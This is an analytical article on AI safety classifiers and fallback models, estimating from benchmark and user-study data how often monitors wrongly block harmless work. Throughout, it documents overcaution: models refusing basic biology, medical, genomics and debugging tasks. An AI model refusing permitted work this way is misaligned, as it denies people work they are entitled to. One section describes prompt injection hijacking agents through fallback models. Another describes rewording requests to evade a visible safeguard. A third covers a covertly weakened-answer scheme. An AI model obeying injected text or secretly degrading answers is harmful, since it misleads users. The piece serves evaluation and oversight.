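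Anthropic also ran standard benchmarks with the monitors switched on. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long technical tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the developer paddo (2026), quotes a footnote from Anthropic that attributes the gap to its cybersecurity safeguards. As paddo points out, the tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation, formal proofs and graphics-processor performance, but not cybersecurity. Opus 4.8 completed the tasks on which these safeguards intervened, so the Fable score combines results from both models.

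The 5.1-point loss implies that the monitors intervened in at least 5.1% of attempts, because each intervention can prevent at most one task from being solved. If Mythos would have solved the affected tasks at its usual rate and Opus 4.8 solved half as many, the share would be about 17%. These estimates include both early blocks and mid-stream stops.

Part of the gap could be chance. According to paddo, each score has a standard error of about two points, which gives the difference a standard error of about 2.8 points if the two runs were independent. The footnote refers to "earlier, less precise" safeguards, so people using the final version may lose less capability.

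### When the weaker model is easier to attack

A fallback can also expose a harmless user to attack. AI agents read web pages and files where an attacker can hide instructions, a technique known as prompt injection. These instructions may trigger a monitor, and a weaker model then takes over the user's job.

Paddo reports that in Anthropic's tests of such attacks on coding agents, one strong attacker caused 64% of requests to go to a fallback model. All the successful attacks came through that model's responses, and none through the 2,826 responses that Fable 5.1 wrote. In a separate test of agents that operate a computer, 21 of 29 successful attacks ran on a fallback model.

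These results don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the same attacks, because the monitor sends the most suspicious requests to the weaker model. But Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with fallbacks measured as slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. A fallback can therefore reduce safety as well as quality. The fallback rates in these tests don't indicate how often fallbacks happen in ordinary use, because the tests consisted of attacks that the monitors are designed to catch.

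### What a company could check

Anthropic could publish more precise figures from what it already records. Its billing depends on whether a block comes before any output or midway through a response, so it must distinguish the two. Anthropic also says, without giving the rates, that as of September 2026 its false positive rates were lowest for the classifiers covering biology, distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers) and the development of frontier language models. It must therefore have an estimate for each category, and the rate for cybersecurity must be higher. It tells users to expect high fallback rates even on routine security tasks.

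A company doesn't need many reviewers to check a monitor's flags. Suppose a monitor flags 0.05% of queries and reviewers read a random sample of 400 flagged ones. If 380 are harmless, about 95% of the flags are wrong, give or take two percentage points. The monitor would then wrongly stop about 0.0475% of all queries. The company could repeat this check separately for early blocks and mid-stream stops, and for subjects such as medicine or programming.

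Anthropic has had the data to do this. When it launched Fable 5, it required business customers to let it keep their traffic for 30 days, partly to help it identify and reduce false positives. Doing this will become harder, at least with large customers' traffic. Eligible businesses can already use Fable 5.1 without any data retention, and a new system lets them store the data on their own cloud infrastructure, where by default they do any human review themselves. Measuring a false positive rate for all traffic would then require customers' cooperation or automated grading.

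Live traffic also changes in response to the monitor. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If the users a monitor interrupts most often leave, its average flag rate falls even though service hasn't improved for those who stay.

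The averages also don't measure how much work users lose each time a monitor stops a response. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) mentions users whose sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

### Looser monitors for approved professionals

Some requests look the same whether a defender or an attacker sends them, so even a very accurate classifier can't tell from the text which one it was. Verification programmes add information about who is asking. In June Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders and critical infrastructure providers, and planned a small programme for biomedical researchers.

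Two broader schemes existed by September. The Cyber Verification Program gave approved security workers access to certain Opus and Sonnet models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards, but it did not yet cover Mythos. The Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gave its first participants access to Mythos 5.1 with monitors adjusted for professional research. All other safeguards stayed on. At first, only US organisations received Mythos 5.1.

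Anthropic has since widened both programmes, as it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* in November 2026. Security teams can now apply for advanced cyber capabilities on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and later models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Customers on Anthropic's enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.1 indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities with the model and gives customers the findings.

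This approach makes more sense when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful virology requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 from the public is harmful, the monitor makes about 53 false stops for each correct one. If vetting reduces the harmful share to one in 100,000, it makes about 5,300 false stops for each correct one. Relaxing the monitor for vetted laboratories would then spare a great deal of legitimate work from interruption and let through very few harmful requests, although a malicious expert could do more damage with an answer than most people could.

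The programmes don't help harmless users who can't qualify. The nursing student with a question about live vaccines isn't a life sciences professional, so whether the student gets an answer depends entirely on how precise the public classifier is. Verification also makes the public model's figures harder to interpret. When virologists and security researchers move to Mythos, Fable loses the users most likely to trigger its monitors, and its average flag rate falls even if the classifier hasn't improved.

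### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's monitor on GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra pauses a suspicious response for a second check, so OpenAI can tolerate more mistakes in the first check than a company whose monitor ends the response at once.

To measure how much this design hinders harmless use, we would need to know how often harmless responses pause and how often those pauses end in a wrong block. If 1% of harmless responses paused and 2% of those pauses ended in a block, users would wait for one harmless answer in 100 and lose one in 5,000. OpenAI reports high scores for avoiding over-refusal in biology, but it measured them with no monitor attached, so we can't get either rate from them.

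OpenAI also has an access scheme for security workers, called Trusted Access for Cyber. George Liu, a blogger who enrolled in it, writes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that it is similar to Anthropic's cyber programme.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* informed the monitors that Google runs on public versions of Gemini. Google's researchers found that existing probes performed poorly on inputs much longer than those in their training data, so they designed new ones to handle longer inputs. A published average for a monitor that comes mostly from short chats may be just as unreliable for people who work with long documents or large codebases.

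## What independent benchmark tests found

Outside testers can't see a company's traffic, but they can give a monitored model tasks with known answers and count how many it completes. The result depends heavily on how they score tasks that the monitor blocks. On one science test, Claude Fable 5 ranked second under one scoring method and 94th under another.

### Three scores from one run

Suppose a monitor diverts a share $q$ of a benchmark's tasks to a fallback model. The main model solves a share $u$ of the tasks it keeps, and a share $v$ of the diverted tasks still end in a correct answer. Testers can then report three scores:

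$$\text{blended} = (1-q)u + qv, \qquad \text{strict} = (1-q)u, \qquad \text{untouched} = u$$

The blended score counts answers from the fallback model, so it describes a product that switches models automatically. The strict score counts every blocked task as a failure, so it describes software without a fallback. The untouched score leaves out the diverted tasks. Testers must know which model answered each task to calculate all three. Some test software now records this, including Inspect, from UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute.

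The ability lost to the monitor is $q(m-v)$ with a fallback and $qm$ without one, where $m$ is the share of the diverted tasks that the main model would have solved without the monitor. None of the three scores measures this loss. Testers could find $m$ by running the same model with its monitors off, but in June 2026 outsiders couldn't independently test even Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with looser monitors.

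Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional and academic work, ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4.8 was the fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports a blended score of 93.18%, which ranked second, and a strict score of 55.56%, which ranked 94th.

The gap between them, 37.62 points, is $qv$. Since the fallback can't have answered more than 100% of the diverted questions correctly, the monitor must have blocked at least 37.6% of the test. Fable 5 must also have kept at least 55.56% of the questions to get that many right, so the monitor can't have blocked more than 44.4%. If both models were equally accurate on the questions they answered, the share was

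$$q = 1 - \frac{55.56}{93.18} \approx 40.4\%$$

The monitor blocked roughly two in five questions from a science exam. With the fallback, the score was still 93.18%, so the monitor lowered it by at most 7 points. Without the fallback, the loss was probably about 38 points or more.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the June classifiers as screening each prompt before it reached Fable 5, so these blocks would have happened before the model produced any output. But Anthropic's safeguards can also stop an answer midway, and the published scores don't separate the two kinds of block.

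### Why the averages barely moved

On the Vals Index, Vals AI's overall measure, the blended score was 75.14% and the strict score 74.92%. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) puts the model roughly 5 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on this index, so Opus 4.8 scored about 70%. If Opus 4.8 did about that well on the diverted tasks, the monitor diverted only about 0.3% of the index. Yet Vals AI also reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The index evidently contained few tasks that set off the monitor, so it may be a reasonable guide to how much capability an accountant would lose, but it is a very poor one for a biologist. As with GPQA, the scores don't separate blocks before output from any stops mid-response.

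Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, used pre-release access from Anthropic to test Fable 5 on its Intelligence Index, which combined ten tests. Fable 5 came first with 64.9, but it fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks, mostly scientific questions, so the published scores blend results from both models. The fallback rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, and 2% on GDPval-AA, a test of real-world work tasks, as Artificial Analysis reported separately. These rates also don't distinguish early blocks from stops midway through a response.

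On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 53%, more than 7 points above Opus 4.8. If each model did about as well on the diverted questions as on the rest, the strict score would have been about 49%, and Fable 5 without monitors would have scored about 53.7%. Under that assumption, diverting one question in eleven to Opus 4.8 lowered Fable 5's score by less than a point, because Opus 4.8 was not much weaker.

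A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows the opposite extreme, a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench. When a monitor diverts every task, the strict score is zero, the untouched score can't be calculated, and the blended score measures only the fallback model, even if it is listed under another model's name.

Some testers produced no score. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to submit its private questions because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days.

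Fallback rates also depend on what testers count. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 in September, it reported that fallback models produced about 4% of output tokens. The June figure for Fable 5, 8%, was a share of tasks, so the two can't be compared directly. If diverted tasks used half as many tokens as the average task, which is plausible for science questions in an index that also includes long agentic jobs, 4% of tokens would equal 8% of tasks, the same rate as in June.

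Artificial Analysis's listed score for Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam had risen from 53% to 55.5% by September. Anthropic loosened the biology classifier in the meantime, but that can't easily explain the whole increase. To gain 2.5 points from 9% of the questions, Fable 5 would have to beat Opus 4.8 by about 28 points on them. Chance or a change in the test setup probably contributed.

### Agents that changed models partway through a task

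Agents' Last Exam tests AI agents on long professional tasks with verifiable outcomes. The current version has 122 reference tasks from 55 sub-industries, according to Snorkel AI, which helped fund the project. In the June test, Fable 5 ran in Claude Code, and the monitors switched some tasks to Opus 4.8 after work had begun. Each switch may have come before or during a response.

Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. In the same comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 15.8%. On the tasks that the monitors diverted, the pass rate was 17.6%. The 5.2-point gap between this rate and Fable 5's is not a reliable measure of how much the monitors lowered the success rate, because the two rates come from different tasks. The monitors diverted tasks based on their subject, mostly science, and those tasks may be easier or harder than the others.

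The diverted tasks may not have been harder than the others, since Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of them after taking over and 15.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone. If Fable 5 would have kept its 7-point lead over Opus 4.8 on the diverted tasks, the monitors lowered the pass rate there by about 7 points, not 5. If the two models are equally good at science tasks, the monitors didn't lower it at all. Fable 5 had also done part of the work before some of the switches, so the 17.6% doesn't reflect Opus 4.8's work alone.

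The published figures aren't quite consistent. The evaluators said that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. If that share was diverted, a pass rate of 17.6% on diverted tasks and 22.8% on the rest would give an overall score of 21.0%. The reported score is 22.0%, which implies that about 15% of tasks were diverted. Perhaps the evaluators counted refusals and diversions differently, or gave some tasks more weight.

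Even a fair comparison would need more tasks. If the June version had about 122 tasks and the monitors diverted 35% of them, the 5.2-point gap would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. An experimenter could estimate the causal effect by sending a random selection of tasks to the fallback, or by running the diverted tasks on Mythos 5.

### Before and after the July classifier

The suspension of Fable 5 created a natural experiment. Anthropic added the stricter cybersecurity classifier before bringing the model back on 1 July. Mercor, a company that builds tests of professional work, tested Fable 5 both before its June launch and after its return.

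APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering test, has two parts. Integration tasks involve building and connecting systems, and observability tasks involve using a running system's records to find faults. APEX-Agents covers work in law, banking and consulting. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives the June software results. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives the later comparison, and Mercor's *Claude Opus 4.8 tops APEX-SWE, places 2nd on APEX-Agents* gives the two-part results for the fallback model.

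| Test | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5, June | Fable 5, July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, overall | 45.3% | 65.5% | 54.8% | −10.7 |
| Integration | 47.3% | 61.3% | 59.3% | −2.0 |
| Observability | 43.3% | 69.7% | 50.3% | −19.3 |
| APEX-Agents | 42.5% | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |

Almost the whole loss fell on observability. This fits the new classifier, which flags more harmless coding and debugging. If the monitors diverted no tasks in June, and each model solved diverted tasks at its usual rate, the share diverted in July would be

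$$q = \frac{69.7 - 50.3}{69.7 - 43.3} \approx 73\%$$

The same calculation gives about 14% for integration. Both figures are inferred from scores, not counted from blocked tasks, and they can't be used to separate tasks blocked early from tasks stopped midway.

Mercor concluded that the new classifier doesn't reduce capability on professional-services work, whatever its effect elsewhere. The flat APEX-Agents score is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In June, Mercor scored Fable 5 only 2.5 points above Opus 4.8 on that test, so diverting a fifth of the tasks to Opus 4.8 would have lowered the blended score by only about half a point. The classifier could have hardly ever fired, or it could have fired fairly often and Opus 4.8 did almost as well.

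Several other things could have moved the scores:

- The June score on APEX-SWE had a margin of error of 6.2 points. If the July run had a similar margin and the two were independent, a change would have to exceed about 9 points to stand out from chance. The overall drop of 10.7 points only just does.
- In June, Fable 5 was the only model Mercor had measured that did better on observability than on integration. If that was partly luck, a second run would have brought the score down without any new classifier.
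- Mercor ran the June tests before release, when the model may have had different safeguards from the ones the public got.
- The APEX-Agents baseline changed. Mercor first gave Fable 5 a score of 45.0%, with an average of 22.6 steps and 924,000 tokens. The July comparison gives the original run 43.6%, 14.3 steps and about 1.37 million tokens, so Mercor had apparently rerun the test or changed how it measured the results.
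- Anthropic could have changed other software around the model during the suspension.

The classifier is still the most likely cause of most of the observability drop, which is large and occurred on the kind of work where Anthropic had warned of more false flags.

Users complained in July that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. According to Paddo, a rerun by BridgeBench, another outside tester, showed that the weights were the same and that a classifier was handing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. A tester who scores those handoffs as zero will measure a much bigger drop than users see when a fallback model answers. On Mercor's observability tasks, for example, diverting 73% of the work lowers the score by 19 points if the fallback model's answers count, but would lower it by 51 points, to about 19%, if diverted tasks scored zero. Anthropic has used both methods. Its Terminal-Bench 4.0 score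 for Fable 5.1 includes Opus 4.8's answers, but on OSWorld and AutomationBench, two other agent tests, it gave Fable 5.1 a zero wherever the safeguards intervened.

### Coding tests of Fable 5.1

In September, Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 with both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives blended and strict scores for five tests. For two of them, it also gives the number of tasks on which a fallback helped, so we can work out the untouched scores. The figures cover both early blocks and mid-response stops.

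| Test | Tasks with fallback | Blended | Strict | Untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |

On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1's strict score of 10.69% means it solved 28 of 262 tasks. All 28 were among the 67 tasks it finished without help, so it solved 41.8% of those. The blended score includes another 32 tasks solved by the fallback models, for a total of 60. The fallback models solved 16.4% of the 195 tasks they worked on. If Fable 5.1 would have solved 41.8% of those as well, the monitors lowered the score by 19 points even with the fallback. If the diverted tasks were harder, the monitors may have lowered it very little. A tester could defend any of the three scores, and the highest is almost four times the lowest.

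The monitors diverted 74% of SRE Bench, close to the 73% inferred for Mercor's observability tasks in July. SRE usually stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running, which overlaps with those tasks. The models, classifiers and tasks differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it makes the earlier estimate more believable.

The effect on legal work was small. Scores fell from 55.29% to 54.33% on Legal Research Bench with strict scoring, and from 6.67% to 5.83% on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, a difference of one task in 120. The Vals Index fell from 67.87% to 66.85%. That drop is larger than the one for Fable 5 in June, but the index seems to have changed between the two tests.

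Two smaller tests show that security work doesn't always trigger the monitors. In June, *Claude Fable 5* (Compagna, 2026) tested the model on 200 tasks that involved fixing real vulnerabilities and found no safety refusals, so the true rate was probably below about 1.5%. The test predates the July classifier, and its result contrasts with Vals AI's report of nearly total refusals on cybersecurity questions. The wording may matter as much as the subject, since a request to repair code looks less dangerous than a question about attacking it.

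*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), which tested programming in Ruby on Rails, found a similar problem. Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a task written like a security tester's report, while Fable 5.1 read the same report and fixed every finding. Fable 5 solved 57 of 63 runs in total and Fable 5.1 solved 58, so Fable 5 would have scored higher if it had passed those three attempts. With only one such task and three attempts, this result is an example of the problem and can't show how often it occurs.

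### A small test of ordinary exam questions

The easiest experiment to repeat used questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, seconds0 took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects and sent them one at a time, asking for a single-letter answer. The classifier blocked 43 of the 120 questions for Fable 5, while the control, Opus 4.8, answered all 120.

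| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how many phases a mixture can have at equilibrium. Because the answers were only one letter long, the stops in effect came before any visible output.

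The control makes the test convincing on its main point, because both models saw the same questions through the same software. But the overall rate of 36% reflects the choice of subjects, half of which are in or near biology and chemistry. The groups are also very small. The author highlights that the classifier blocked high-school biology questions more often than virology questions (15 against 11), but a difference that large would occur about one time in ten even if the true rates were equal. The classifier blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, but the true rate for those subjects could still be several per cent.

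The author warns that these rates reflect the classifier at launch, when Anthropic was deliberately blocking almost all biology. Anthropic has since cut biology fallbacks sharply, so the rates are not a reliable guide to the current classifier.

### Biology analyses that stopped partway

The most direct evidence on where in a task the monitors intervene comes from LatchBio, which makes software for biological data. On the day Anthropic released Fable 5.1, LatchBio published results from 10,552 runs across its benchmarks, which covered several kinds of molecular data, drug development and biosecurity.

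The model refused every long task and nearly all the tasks on biosecurity and therapeutics. On one drug-development benchmark, TxBench-PP, it answered 7 tasks out of 100. It also refused almost all tasks on pathogen biology, such as antimicrobial resistance or how viruses escape immunity. Anthropic means to restrict some of that work, so these refusals aren't all false stops. But the model also refused to interpret human genomes, for example to assess how a person's genetic variants affect their response to a drug, and the danger of that work is much less clear.

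It seldom refused to write data-processing scripts or choose a statistical test, and it never refused work on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. It also accepted requests for simple counts of genetic differences. A geneticist could therefore get help building an analysis but lose that help when they reached the question the analysis was meant to answer.

Refusal rates varied widely between the two harnesses LatchBio used, the programs that give a model its instructions and tools and carry out its commands. On SpatialBench-Verified, the model refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Pi had more refusals on every benchmark LatchBio tried with this model, but with Opus 5, Claude Code had more on everything except biosecurity. LatchBio doesn't identify the cause, but it may be that each harness adds its own text to what the classifier reads. A refusal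 rate measured in one harness may therefore not hold in another, even for the same model and tasks.

In LatchBio's tests, most refusals on the biosecurity benchmarks came almost immediately, which suggests that the classifier had blocked the request before any output. On the other benchmarks, most came after the model had started its analysis. In the median case, the model had already written about 1,900 output tokens and about 500 tokens of reasoning, and had run four commands. At Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million output tokens, 1,900 tokens cost about ten cents, so the main loss is the unfinished analysis and the time spent on it.

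In 40% of these cases, the model had opened an .h5ad file, a common format for measurements from individual cells. LatchBio takes this as a sign that the model reads the raw data before the refusal. The classifier could therefore allow a researcher's request, then stop the model several steps later because of the contents of the researcher's own file.

Some of these may not be mid-response stops. An agent works in a loop in which the model writes a command, the harness runs it, and the output goes back to the model in the next request. If a classifier fires on that output, it blocks the new request before the model replies, whereas if it fires on the model's commentary, it cuts off a response. LatchBio's counts combine the two, and they may also include refusals by the model itself. Both kinds of block leave the user with an unfinished analysis, which tests of single questions cannot show.

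The refusals also made it hard to measure what users were missing. LatchBio couldn't easily compare the scores of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, because few tasks got through and they differed in difficulty. With only 7 answered tasks, one more success would raise the score on those tasks by 14 points. LatchBio relied on examples instead. In one, different tools had found different numbers of deletions in a genome. Fable 5.1 counted only those that at least two tools agreed on, while Opus 5 accepted all of them and greatly overcounted. In another, Opus 5 treated repeated samples from the same people as independent and got the wrong answer, and Fable 5.1 did not. LatchBio recommends falling back to Opus 5, which would avoid losing the task, but on problems like these it could replace a correct analysis with a plausible wrong one.

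### Later models and other companies

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, but outside testers don't seem to have published separate blended and strict scores for it yet, so the September results are the latest detailed ones for this model family.

Less capable Claude models have monitors too. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a test with a single prompt about using saponin, a plant compound, to break open human cells in clinical samples. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist graded the best answers from two of the open models at 85% and Opus 5's answer at 75%. One prompt is little evidence of refusal rates, but the test shows that a researcher stopped by a monitor may be able to get a better answer elsewhere, in this case for as little as five cents.

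Open-weight models can also refuse many harmless requests. appliedscientific's *RefusalBench* compares models on biological research prompts. Among nine models that reliably refused clearly dangerous requests, the share of harmless requests refused ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. A later Kimi model, K3, was one of those that answered the saponin question. These rates measure over-refusal in general, whether it comes from the model or a monitor, rather than stops partway through an answer. They do show that reliably refusing dangerous requests doesn't require refusing many harmless ones.

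SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeats its test over time, which helps to separate the effects of models from those of the monitors around them. BioTIER has 542 biology prompts, written by experts and sorted by risk. Between 6 October and 5 November 2026, most scores for models from ten developers hardly changed, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. A jump like this in a released model probably reflects new safeguards, and it made results from even a week earlier out of date.

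SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which covers an OpenAI model, describes the kind of comparison that the tests of Fable lacked. SecureBio had access to versions built on the same underlying model: one with full production safeguards, one with the biology classifiers switched off, and one with no biology safeguards at all. It used them mainly to study misuse. Running the same comparison on harmless work would measure $m$ directly and separate the effect of the monitor from that of safety training.

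## What interrupted and downgraded answers do to users

Benchmarks measure how many tasks a monitor disrupts, but not what users do next. In most studies of users' reactions, participants read refusals and rate them.

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people in the US each rated eight chatbot exchanges. Every request came with an invented motive, either harmless or malicious. In one, the participant took the role of a humorist collecting classic jokes for a coffee-table book. The chatbot either answered fully, refused flatly, refused with a reason, offered something related, or gave a vague, general answer with no sign that it was leaving anything out.

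Participants preferred full answers, whatever their assigned motive, and flat refusals generally did worst. Vague answers lowered positive ratings, such as helpfulness and satisfaction, by less than half as much as flat refusals did. This is encouraging for methods that train models to give safe partial answers, but the researchers designed the vague answers to create an illusion of compliance. The participants were also playing a role and never had to use the answers, and someone who needed them might have been less forgiving.

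Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 answers each. Some answers were correct, some were plausible but wrong, and, for most participants, two or four were refusals. On a five-point scale, people rated the wrong answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones, but they were still roughly 1.5 points more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals. If the same holds when a monitor falls back to a weaker model, users will prefer that model's answer to a refusal even when the answer is wrong. Satisfaction ratings would then be a poor measure of the quality users lose.

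When two of the 18 answers were refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. The reasons concerned missing or conflicting information, so users might respond differently to a safety notice. Average satisfaction over all 18 answers was 0.16 points lower with two explained refusals than with none. The low ratings of the two refusals account for the whole drop, so the refusals don't seem to have lowered satisfaction with the other answers.

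Participants who strongly disliked uncertainty minded refusals more than others did, rating the systems that refused 0.41 points lower overall than the one that never did. They were also worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones, so a plausible mistake by a fallback model might be more likely to mislead them.

A refusal may matter more to someone in distress. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental health support and 21 professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users rated example refusals 3.64 on average and professionals rated them 4.07, both close to neutral. Opinions varied widely within each group, and both groups expected the short-term effects to be worse than the long-term ones.

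### Whether users send another message

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used existing chat logs from 15 models to measure users' behaviour instead of their opinions. A language model chooses tokens partly at random, so it may refuse one request and answer an almost identical one. Kireyev used this variation, adjusting for the content and riskiness of the prompts, to estimate how a refusal changes the chance that the user sends another message.

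Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made users 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. All the prompts had at least a slight risk score, so some of the refusals were probably correct.

For GPT-3.5, the estimate went the other way, with refusals making users 8.2 points more likely to send another message, though the margin of error included no effect. Kireyev attributes the increase to persistent users who kept retrying the refused request. A company that measures only whether users send another message could mistake these retries for satisfaction.

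### Answers that stop, disappear or change hands

All of these studies concern refusals or vague answers, not answers cut off midway. Studies of how text appears or changes on the screen are closer to that case. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (Candello, Azmat and colleagues, 2025), 57 people rated corrected responses, sometimes shown with the harmful originals. This resembles seeing text withdrawn, except that the text withdrawn after a false stop is harmless. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) varied the speed and order in which AI text appeared in a document, but not whether the text was complete.

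Researchers could test these effects directly by giving people a task and showing them the same answer in full, cut off halfway, withdrawn halfway, or finished by a weaker model. They would have to check whether people completed the task correctly, because people can be satisfied with a wrong answer. A truncated answer could be better than a refusal if the useful part came first, even if the closing warnings were lost.

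Retrying can also fail. *The Violation State* (2026) describes conversations in which ChatGPT blocked a request and then kept blocking harmless ones, such as a request for a modern kitchen design. In 13 of 30 affected conversations, the model attributed the new blocks to the earlier requests, though a model's account of its own safeguards isn't strong evidence of the cause. In four cases, it suggested starting a new conversation as a workaround. All of these conversations involved blocked requests, not answers stopped partway through.

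The evidence on how users react to weaker substitutes comes mainly from people who were already angry. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed posts from #Keep4o, a campaign against OpenAI's removal of its GPT-4o model. Users described learning the model's quirks and building their work around its output, then losing it without warning. Some found the replacement less creative and less reliable for professional tasks. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) also found complaints about routing and safety mechanisms that changed how the model behaved. Losing a model permanently is a bigger change than getting one answer from a fallback model, and campaigners aren't typical users. But the posts suggest that a switch can affect users more than the difference in benchmark scores would indicate, because instructions refined for one model may not suit another.

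### The hidden safeguard of June 2026

Fable 5 launched with one restriction that users couldn't see working. Anthropic disclosed in the model's 319-page system card that it would limit Fable's help with developing frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic's system would make the answer less effective by changing the prompt, steering the model's activations or applying light fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The estimate covers only these weakened answers, not responses blocked before output or stopped midway.

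Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a ban does little to stop the people most willing to break it.

Researchers and developers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called the policy "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it did for biology. Within two days Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

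Anthropic also warned that the change would cause more false positives. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces its explanation. When a safeguard is visible, an attacker can reword a request until the fallback notice stops appearing. To resist this, the safeguard has to cover a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. A hidden safeguard can be narrower because attackers learn much less from each attempt when they can't tell whether it has fired. Anthropic didn't say how many more false positives to expect.

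Thezvi accepts this reasoning but still considers the hidden version worse, because far more people would worry about it than it would affect. On this view, visibly downgrading ten times as many requests would do less damage.

The suspicion would usually be wrong, except at organisations whose answers the safeguard often weakens. Suppose 5% of Fable's normal answers about machine learning are poor. At an organisation the safeguard never affects, every poor answer is an ordinary mistake. But if the affected organisations send 0.1% of all traffic and receive all the weakened answers, the safeguard weakens about 30% of their answers. If all of those come out poor, it causes roughly nine in ten of the poor answers they get. A university group studying how models learn couldn't tell whether it was affected, so it wouldn't know whether to fix its question, distrust the model or redo the experiment.

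Users also can't report a hidden safeguard's mistakes, so Anthropic's expectation of "very few false positives" would have been hard for outsiders to check. After the reversal, Anthropic asked people to report wrongly flagged requests through feedback buttons and an appeal form. Some critics also worried about benchmarking, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A tester who scored a weakened answer would have attributed the poor result to the model rather than the safeguard.

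Thezvi points out that every AI company's training suppresses some answers in ways users can't see. Testers can measure the effects of training, but a hidden monitor can weaken one laboratory's work without ever firing during a test. The visible version therefore seems better for harmless users, unless it flags far more of them. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

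### Reports of harmless work blocked

The visible safeguards drew complaints from the first day. The Verge, a technology news site, tested Fable 5 with basic biology questions. According to ifeng's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), a Chinese report on the test, Fable declined to explain cell membranes, mitochondria and how mRNA vaccines work. It also declined medical questions about the causes of hay fever, how asthma drugs work and how antibiotic resistance develops. It occasionally answered some questions, such as "What is DNA?" Opus 4.8 fully answered almost every question Fable declined, so the refusals were mostly an annoyance for users with simple questions.

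Individual results went out of date quickly. The question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade when Understanding AI asked it the day after the launch, but it soon got a normal answer.

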